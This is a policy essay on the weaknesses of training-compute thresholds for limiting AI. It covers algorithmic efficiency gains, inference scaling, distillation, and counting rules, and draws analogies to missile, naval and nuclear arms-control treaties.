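The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k required models that differed in size and little else. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, met that condition and gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

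The estimate depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The slope for Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4, while that for Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues (2025) distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

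The rate of 16 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Scher took a series of capability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to them on a logarithmic scale. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. Between 2023 and 2025, the median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

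Trend lines fitted to so few points can have absurd slopes. At one capability level, the estimated efficiency gain was a factor of about 30,000 a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4 and, as Epoch AI notes, reached similar performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 240 million, in a year.

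A critic commenting on Scher's post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result, since their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for the quantity Scher was measuring, and forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the next year. The median therefore looks more trustworthy than the 60 in the title.

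### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured how quickly later developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much the largest models improve because of better methods rather than more compute. Frontier progress is hard to observe because nobody in 2012 trained a model with the compute of 2023, so researchers have to train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

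Catching up is usually faster. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and, according to Epoch AI, took 3 percent of the compute used for the original. Followers also know that their goal is reachable, and they often learn something about how the leader reached it. The leader may also have wasted compute, which makes it easier to beat. A developer trying to do something for the first time has none of these advantages.

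The main threat to a ban line is that smaller training runs will catch up with larger ones. Its drafters would fear a skill that a large run had already produced, or was about to, and would need to know when a smaller run could produce it too. Scher's rate comes from a period when leading developers could train models as large as they liked, and followers could learn from those models. If developers obeyed a ban, they would train no new teacher models above the line. Distillation helps a small model approach its teacher, but can't by itself take it to a level that no model has reached. So a factor of 16 is probably too high for skills that no model had when the treaty began. The higher rates remain plausible for skills that existing models already have, because smaller models could still learn from those models.

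### Gains that depend on scale

All three estimates assume that efficiency improves over time at the same rate for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. The trend Ho and colleagues (2024) found implied a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

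Most of the missing savings seem to appear only in large training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, it came to 352-fold. Balancing model size and amount of text better, as DeepMind's scaling-law study had recommended, contributed another factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements contributed a combined 2.6. The product is about 3,360 over the period, or a factor of 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance account for 88 percent of that gain.

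If that is right, the formula C₀ ÷ g^t is too simple, because g depends on the size of the training run. A group working with 10^16 FLOP might have gained only a factor of 20 in a decade, less than it gained from faster chips. The measured rate also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues considered ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A treaty signed today would start from the transformer, so the historical rate may be a poor guide. The treaty's threshold might erode little for years and then a great deal at once, when somebody found a better design.

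Developers who can't scale up may also never notice ideas that help only in large runs, because those ideas look unremarkable in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. If so, a ban on large runs would also slow the research that erodes the ban line.

This is limited evidence, because the largest of the transformers had only 29 million parameters and the conclusions about 2023 come from extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out later advances such as reasoning models, and they ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than a few innovations whose benefits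 appear at scale.

The essay's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Its author admits that the estimate might be different on another day. Drafters who wanted a single planning figure could defend 3 or 10 about equally well.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3, the model underlying R1, in December 2024, after a main training run of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the company used a cluster of 2,048 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B.

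The rate of progress implied by V3 depends on which older model it is compared with. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, six times as much as V3. If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed for that level fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. V3 was probably better, which would make the true factor higher. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3 and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's own tests showed V3 ahead of it on most measures, and an elevenfold reduction in five months works out to a factor of about 350 a year. This second comparison mostly shows that Meta's model used a lot of compute for what it could do.

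Better algorithms alone are unlikely to explain V3's efficiency. Epoch AI compares V3 with GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, for which Gundlach and colleagues allow a twofold gain, along with other refinements. Much of the remaining gain presumably came from the training text, which developers now filter heavily and partly generate with other models.

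A legal threshold based only on training compute treats Falcon 180B, V3 and V3.2-Exp almost identically, although capability at that level of compute rose a long way in the two years over which they came out. All three used well under 10^25 FLOP. Falcon 180B, from 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24, slightly more than V3. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, also took 3.8 × 10^24 by an Epoch AI estimate quoted in the discussion of Scher's post. It scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used, which put it in the highest band in the data.

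### The largest runs grow as well

Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs rose further above the threshold. Erben and colleagues attribute the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute to more chips, faster chips and longer training runs, with the number of chips now the main cause. Had the largest runs kept up that pace from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, they would have reached between 1.3 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026, more than a hundred times the European threshold. The real figure may well be lower, because training compute seems to have grown little recently. But Llama 3.1 405B had already exceeded the threshold almost fourfold in July 2024.

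The number of models above 10^25 has risen accordingly, though the counts are partly guesswork. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10^25, such as the original GPT-4. This made sense when good scores required large training runs. As efficiency improves, the search turns up more models like V3 that reached those scores with less compute, and someone has to estimate the compute of each candidate.

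Forecasts of the count have varied widely. In their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their uncertainty range across those dates ran from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch AI's count of just over 30 in mid-2025 is close to the bottom of that range. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. If that is roughly right, the figure of 2,007 for 2026 was too high by a factor of at least six. Slower growth helps the Commission's staff, but 30 models is already more than the ten to twenty that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should pick out, and the count of models ever trained can only rise.

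### Too many models and the wrong ones

Suppose that in 2023 the largest training runs and the smallest run that could produce a dangerous skill both took 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs then grow 4.5-fold a year, while the compute needed for the dangerous skill falls threefold a year. By 2026 the largest runs take about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the smallest dangerous run takes 3.7 × 10^23. The ratio between them has grown 13.5-fold each year, to almost 2,500.

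A threshold still at 10^25 sits in the middle of that gap and produces two kinds of error. It covers many models that are no longer near the frontier, including some from 2023 and 2024. It also misses any model that has the dangerous skill but was trained with between 3.7 × 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold reduces the first error and worsens the second, and lowering it does the opposite. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover V3, but also Falcon 180B and a large share of the more than 200 models that had passed 10^23 by the time of the law-journal count. Erben and colleagues mention that adding a condition on when a model was trained would partly help by excluding old, inefficient models, but they warn that it would complicate the rules considerably.

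The size of the second error depends on what counts as dangerous, and the evidence here is about general benchmark scores. Nobody has shown that V3 or V3.2-Exp can do the harm a treaty would aim to prevent. But a developer using well under 10^25 FLOP can come close to the leading models of the day, so if those models become dangerous, models trained with less compute are likely to follow within a few years and perhaps within months.

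Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency, though they stressed the uncertainty. They described efficiency growing faster as one of two developments that could undermine their approach, because thresholds would then have to come down. Compute was growing faster if efficiency grew at the rate of 3 given by Ho and colleagues (2024), but not if it grew at the later central estimate of 6 from Ho and colleagues (2025). The intervals are too wide to settle which was growing faster.

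If everyone obeys a ban on training runs above a fixed compute limit, the frontier stops moving away from the limit and the number of models above it stops growing. Models trained below the limit can still become more capable as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if training compute stayed constant, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier as a whole has been rising by 0.55 points a year. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a developer restricted to runs of a constant size would take about three and a half years to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's. This assumes that research into better methods continues at its present pace. A ban might slow that research, and some proposals would forbid it.

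Drafters could allow for efficiency gains by setting the threshold a factor of m below the compute that a dangerous skill requires today. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the threshold would block training runs capable of producing that skill for ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years. A hundredfold margin lasts a little over four years when g is 3, about two and a half years when it is 6, and twenty months when it is 16. To last ten years when g is 3, the margin would have to be about 59,000. For a skill that takes 10^25 FLOP today, that means banning every training run above 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, a limit that would reach well into ordinary university research.

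## Capability gained outside the counted training

Better methods let a developer get more capability from a training run of a given size. A developer can also improve a model after its main run, by letting it work longer on each answer or by training it further on its own attempts, and can use a large model to teach a small one. Companies routinely do all of this because it often costs less than a bigger run. These techniques can raise capability a lot while barely changing the compute that a threshold counts.

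### Longer reasoning

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it uses compute every time. Passing a token through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, as it does in training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds an amount that grows with the length of the text. At two FLOP per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it first writes 50,000 tokens of working. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't add to the model's training compute.

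A model can use extra tokens to write out intermediate steps, check them and change course, as OpenAI's "reasoning" model o1 did in late 2024. It can also produce many separate answers, and a vote or a scoring program then picks one. Each tenfold increase in the compute used tends to add about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

How much a model gains depends heavily on the task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on work that takes people a long time. Reasoning seems not to help with translation. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested models on about 18,100 sentence pairs, and those that reasoned before translating scored slightly more than one percentage point lower on a standard quality measure.

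### The price of a tenfold saving

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several ways of trading training compute against inference compute in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). Their rule of thumb was that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. They also warned that no precise figure holds for every technique and domain, in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

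Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked that rule against newer models. The study grouped published test runs by the model's estimated training compute, then averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. Its main comparison is of the tokens needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14. Both factors fall within the older range.

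Inference compute probably rises by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by shrinking the model and its training text by the same factor, the model has about a third as many parameters. Using fourteen times as many tokens then takes only four or five times as much inference compute.

The study compares groups of models from different developers and dates, and the training compute of most closed models is an outside estimate. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training above a fixed threshold, and concluded that such thresholds remain viable. A reader less sympathetic to thresholds might give more weight to the finding that models trained with a tenth of the compute reached the same score.

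OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, since they came out on the same day and the larger used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service work. These gains are estimated from only two reasoning settings for each model, but they suggest that inference is a poor substitute for training on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla at one point concludes the opposite, that substitution works best on harder and longer tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the SciCode result, where extra tokens widened the gap between the two models.

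Two mathematical studies give reasons to expect this pattern, though both use models far simpler than a language model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a system that draws many candidate answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. Extra candidates help more than extra training examples when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training increases the benefit of extra attempts up to a point, so the best policy is to keep training until that benefit stops growing.

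It is less clear how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But those are two different models, and being able to use that much inference compute doesn't necessarily improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens, in every half-year of releases with enough data. However, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time, and the study did not cover repeated sampling, which might allow further substitution. There is decent evidence that inference can save one order of magnitude of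 training compute, but a saving of three is still conjecture.

Cost also limits the exchange, but less for someone who needs only a few answers and can spend heavily on each. The supply of inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

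### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

Models use long reasoning well largely because developers train them to. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on some science and mathematics tests.

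Reinforcement learning is training, so a threshold can include it, but it may add too little compute to take a model over the threshold. Erben and colleagues report an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on post-training. If the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for its base model, V3, made up the other 80 percent, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training turned V3 into a rival of o1, yet the total stayed well below the European threshold. Drafters could instead set a separate limit for post-training. MIRI proposes 10^23 FLOP, which R1's post-training would have exceeded about eightfold.

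xAI's Grok 4 had a different result. The company reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the main run, roughly 10^26 FLOP, and Ord judges that performance did not improve significantly. He calls this evidence inconclusive. Still, R1 and Grok 4 together suggest that an operation spent on reinforcement learning can be worth much more or much less than one spent on the main run. A total that adds them up is a precise count of operations but a rough guide to capability.

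Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference done during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. Its network suggested moves, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better ones. Training then taught the network to suggest those better moves without the search, and the process repeated with the stronger network. According to figures in Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and training on the result took about 10^11, so the search used more than 99 percent of the compute.

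After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the scale used for Go players, while the best humans were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. The network alone could now play at a level that had first required heavy inference.

Ord considers it plausible that language models might improve rapidly in the same way. He also lists many ways the method could stall, and wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet visibly made it work. Most useful tasks lack the undisputed result that ends every game of Go. If the method did work, a language model's counted training compute would depend greatly on whether the rules included the attempts as well as the parameter updates.

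### Distillation

Distillation uses inference compute to generate examples with a large model, then a modest amount of training compute to train a small model on them. The small model's training-compute total does not include the compute used to train the large model, and laws can differ on whether it includes the compute used to generate the examples.

Erben and colleagues describe gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent. Researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent by training it on high-quality synthetic examples, which added only about 2 percent to the compute used in its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent.

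GSM8K is a narrow test, and small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects. According to one recent estimate, reasoning improves across a broader range of tests once models reach about 1.6 billion parameters, which is still very small by current standards. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European threshold.

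Small models are cheap to run, so many companies now train them on far more text than would give the lowest prediction error for the compute used. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that would minimize that error. These developers use more compute in training to make each answer cheaper to produce. Two equally capable models can therefore have quite different training compute totals because one developer expected more customers.

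### Range and payload in missile controls

Governments that restrict missile exports have dealt with a similar trade-off for decades. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began in April 1987, as a voluntary arrangement with 35 members. Members apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) stresses that the regime is an informal standard with no binding provisions. The regime is therefore a precedent for how to write a rule, but not for how to make states obey it.

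A missile with a lighter payload flies further. In a simple approximation that ignores air resistance and gravity during the burn:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(launch mass ÷ mass after the fuel is gone)

range ≈ speed² ÷ g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A hypothetical missile with 3 tonnes of fuel, a 1-tonne structure and an exhaust speed of 2,000 metres a second can carry 1,250 kilograms about 290 kilometres, which is below the range limit. With 500 kilograms on board, it can fly about 490 kilometres, which is above the limit.

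The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires governments reviewing an export to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. It defines range as the greatest distance the design allows, with full tanks, the best trajectory and no wind, regardless of any operating restrictions the owner adopts. Governments therefore judge a missile by what it could do, whatever load the buyer plans to carry. Missiles that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload fall into a second category, where governments have more discretion.

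### Counting training and inference together

The obvious way to combine training and inference is to add them up. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* does this with a formula for dividing a fixed budget:

total compute = (training samples × cost of each) + (attempts at inference × cost of each)

For a language model, using the costs that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give, this becomes roughly:

total FLOP = 6ND + 2NT

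N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and T is the number of tokens processed at inference. In the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the first term is 1.2 × 10^25. If the model reasons for a million tokens about one problem, the second term is 2 × 10^17, which is sixty million times smaller. The reasoning therefore barely changes the sum, though it may determine whether the model solves the problem.

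If the compute for every answer a model ever gives were added to its training compute, the total would mostly reflect how many people use the model. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a model's training and inference each take 10^26 FLOP. Running twice as many copies raises the total from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP and doubles the output, but it doesn't make any copy more capable.

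The missile regime doesn't add kilograms to kilometres. It asks how much of one a design can exchange for the other, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, does something closer to that. It adjusts training compute with an "inference multiplier", so that a small model with a lot of inference can rank alongside a larger one with less. The exchange rates measured so far suggest a multiplier of roughly this form:

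equivalent training compute = training compute × r^k

r is the factor by which inference rises above an ordinary answer, and k is the exchange rate. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb puts k between 0.5 and 1, and the GPQA result puts it at about 0.86. The formula also needs a ceiling, because gains level off. *GATE* cites the 2023 study for the view that most individual techniques can shift at most one or two orders of magnitude. With a ceiling of 100, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as at most 10^26.

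An engineer can calculate a missile's exchange rate from its masses and exhaust speed, whatever its payload is for, but a language model's exchange rate, k, depends on the task. It was negative for translation and, in the gpt-oss comparison, differed between programming and customer service. The parties to a treaty would need to know k for whichever dangerous skill worried them, but public measurements mostly cover science, mathematics and other tests with checkable answers.

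Users choose r after training, but this alone need not make the measure unworkable. A missile's owner also chooses the payload after buying the missile, so the regime rates the design at its maximum. Drafters could likewise rate each model at the most inference it can usefully run. However, a model's maximum can rise when somebody writes a better program for directing its reasoning, whereas a missile's is fixed until somebody rebuilds it. Nobody can measure a model's maximum before the model exists, so the treaty would also lose the benefit of a figure known in advance.

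A simpler approach is to assume the same multiplier for every model and lower the threshold to match. With a multiplier of 100, a limit meant to stop models equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would have to be set at 10^23 FLOP, which hundreds of models already exceed. Any margin for future efficiency gains would lower the threshold further.

Inspectors would find inference much harder to count than training. Ansari notes that large, identifiable customers book long training jobs, while inference consists of a vast number of small requests, many of them sent by software. Ord adds that inference can run in many scattered data centres, while training benefits from having its chips in one place. Users can also run models with public parameters on their own machines. Erben and colleagues exclude inference by later users from thresholds aimed at developers, though they allow that a unified measure could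 be useful in some contexts.

Ord suggests that regulators could keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the main training run and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained for heavy use of inference. This compromise resembles the missile regime's second category, and a developer would know before release which threshold applied. Ord concedes that it would blur a clear line. He also points out that the code of practice for Europe's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. If a threshold is for reporting, inference compute may be better handled in such a code than in the threshold itself, since evaluators can test a finished model with a generous token budget and don't need to convert inference compute into training compute.

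### Why the largest models keep their lead

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that strong reasoning models still start from large training runs. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Erben and colleagues say that later techniques build on sufficient main training, and Ord, despite his worries about thresholds, expects the most capable models to keep using large amounts of compute. A model that has never learned a programming language, for example, gains little from a thousand attempts at writing a program in it.

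Extra inference helps large models too, so it leaves the ranking of models mostly intact. This is a good defence of a reporting line meant to find the leading models, but a weaker defence of a ban line, which has to keep every model below some level of capability. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that answers briefly. At the exchange rates between training and inference compute measured so far, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might show the same skill on some tasks if it used 10 to 100 times as much inference, and its training total would not change.

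## Counting rules: what goes into the total

Leaving inference out of a model's training total is a counting rule, and a treaty would need many more. Governments also had to decide what to count when they limited warships in 1922 and nuclear missiles in 1991, and they did so in different ways.

### Tons and warheads

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons each. To apply the cap, the five governments needed a common way to weigh ships, because a battleship's weight changes by thousands of tons as it burns fuel, and navies quoted weights with different amounts of fuel aboard. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the finished ship with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel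 made the figures comparable and meant that navies with oceans to cross did not have to give up armour for range.

The definition was clear, but navies still found ways to exceed the limits. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers under a special limit of 33,000 tons each. They weighed about 36,000 tons each, but the US Navy listed them at 33,000, relying on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack. Italy cheated by building *Zara*-class cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton cruiser limit by more than a tenth. The British confirmed this in 1936 only because one of them, *Gorizia*, had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs. The Italian battleship *Littorio*, laid down in 1934 as a 35,000-ton ship, weighed about 40,700 tons. The treaty provided for no inspections, so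 each government had to accept the weights others declared or estimate them from a ship's dimensions.

The treaty ended for a different reason. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States, and Japanese leaders came to find that ratio intolerable. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, gave up some accuracy for a count that both sides could check. It allowed each country 6,000 warheads, but a missile in its silo looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or ten. The two governments therefore agreed to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18 and three for the American Minuteman III. Satellites could count the silos, and inspectors could examine a few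 missiles at short notice to check that none carried more than its assigned number. The count was sometimes far from the true number, since a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry sixteen bombs.

### Two ways to count operations

A developer can count a training run from the hardware or from the model, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

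training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the developer achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

The model method is the familiar rule of thumb:

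C ≈ 6ND

D is again the number of training tokens, but N includes only the active parameters, those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, while counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25, well above it.

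Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a simpler case because it uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token. It trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the passage. Attention takes more computation as passages get longer. Meta trained Llama mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 percent of the training on passages of 131,000. According to Erben and colleagues, a detailed calculation that accounts for attention at these lengths gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 7 percent more.

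The hardware method should give a similar answer. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, could say only that the total was probably between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25.

Developers who know all the inputs estimate training compute more accurately. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published detail to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the difference was at most about twofold, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

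Their remedy is to require both estimates and average them, but their study uses two different averages. The main text uses the geometric mean, and the annex with the proposed official guidance uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For a model with estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24, so the model exceeds the European threshold only by the geometric mean. The discrepancy is probably a drafting error, but rival states could end up disputing compliance over it.

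### What a twofold error means

The European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a twofold error can't make a model at one appear to be at the other. Such an error matters only for models within a factor of two of a threshold. That is tolerable for a reporting threshold meant to catch the largest models of the day, since most of them will be well above it.

Developers would plan runs just below a ban line, so many more models would be close to it, and an error in a developer's favour would give that developer an advantage. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer who trains with twice the permitted compute gets results that law-abiding rivals will reach about eight months later. That lead is useful commercially, and military planners might value it more.

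The European Commission explicitly lets developers use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits. The estimate decides whether they have to notify the Commission, so a developer who honestly arrives at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to report, although the true total could be almost 1.3 × 10^25. The two permitted methods differ by 40 percent on average, which is more than the permitted error.

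The Commission needs a margin like this because it wants the estimate before training begins, when the developer can only forecast utilisation. But 30 percent is large by the standards of older limits. *Littorio* was 16 percent overweight, and Italy's rivals would have called that a violation. A treaty could allow for error by setting the legal limit somewhat below the level that worries the parties. They would still have to agree on whether an estimate slightly above the limit was a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union failed for years to settle that question for nuclear tests.

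### What counts as training

Measurement error is small compared with disagreement about what to measure. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, the total includes computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission adds that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions and says they may change.

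That broad count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, which helps identify general-purpose models, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the same model can have two official totals.

Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test that would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself would count because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the network that generated them. A general collection of machine-written exercises would not, since anyone could train another model on it.

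| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Every operation counts equally | Same, with special treatment for one-bit designs |
| Private synthetic data | Count its generation, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could use it |
| Public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out if other models could use it |
| Distillation | Leave out the large model's training | Leave out its training, but count the signals it produces for the small model |
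| Merged models | Count the training of everything combined | Count shared training once and add the rest, or in some cases count only the largest model |
| Abandoned runs | Leave out if people only learned from them | Leave out |

**Precision.** Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with, for example from 16 bits to 8, typically doubles the operations it performs each second. A model trained on shorter numbers is only slightly worse for the same number of operations, so it is reasonable to count all operations equally. But in the hardware method, the developer has to use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training, and using the speed for a different format can double or halve the total.

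Extreme designs such as BitNet, a model that replaces most multiplications with much simpler one-bit operations, are harder to count. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6ND might fall to 0.16 for such models, but they base that figure on energy savings rather than the number of operations. For the earlier example of 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total would fall from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 3.2 × 10^23, a larger ratio than the one between the European and American thresholds. The Commission's equal-counting rule avoids the problem, provided that people agree on what counts as one operation in such a design.

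**Synthetic data.** A developer may generate a hundred answers and train on the best ten. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate all hundred, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Erben and colleagues argue against counting any of this compute when the data are reusable. They point out that nobody counts the effort that went into human writing, and that an auditor can't easily tell which texts in a collection came from a model, let alone which model. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, drew on seventeen models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute.

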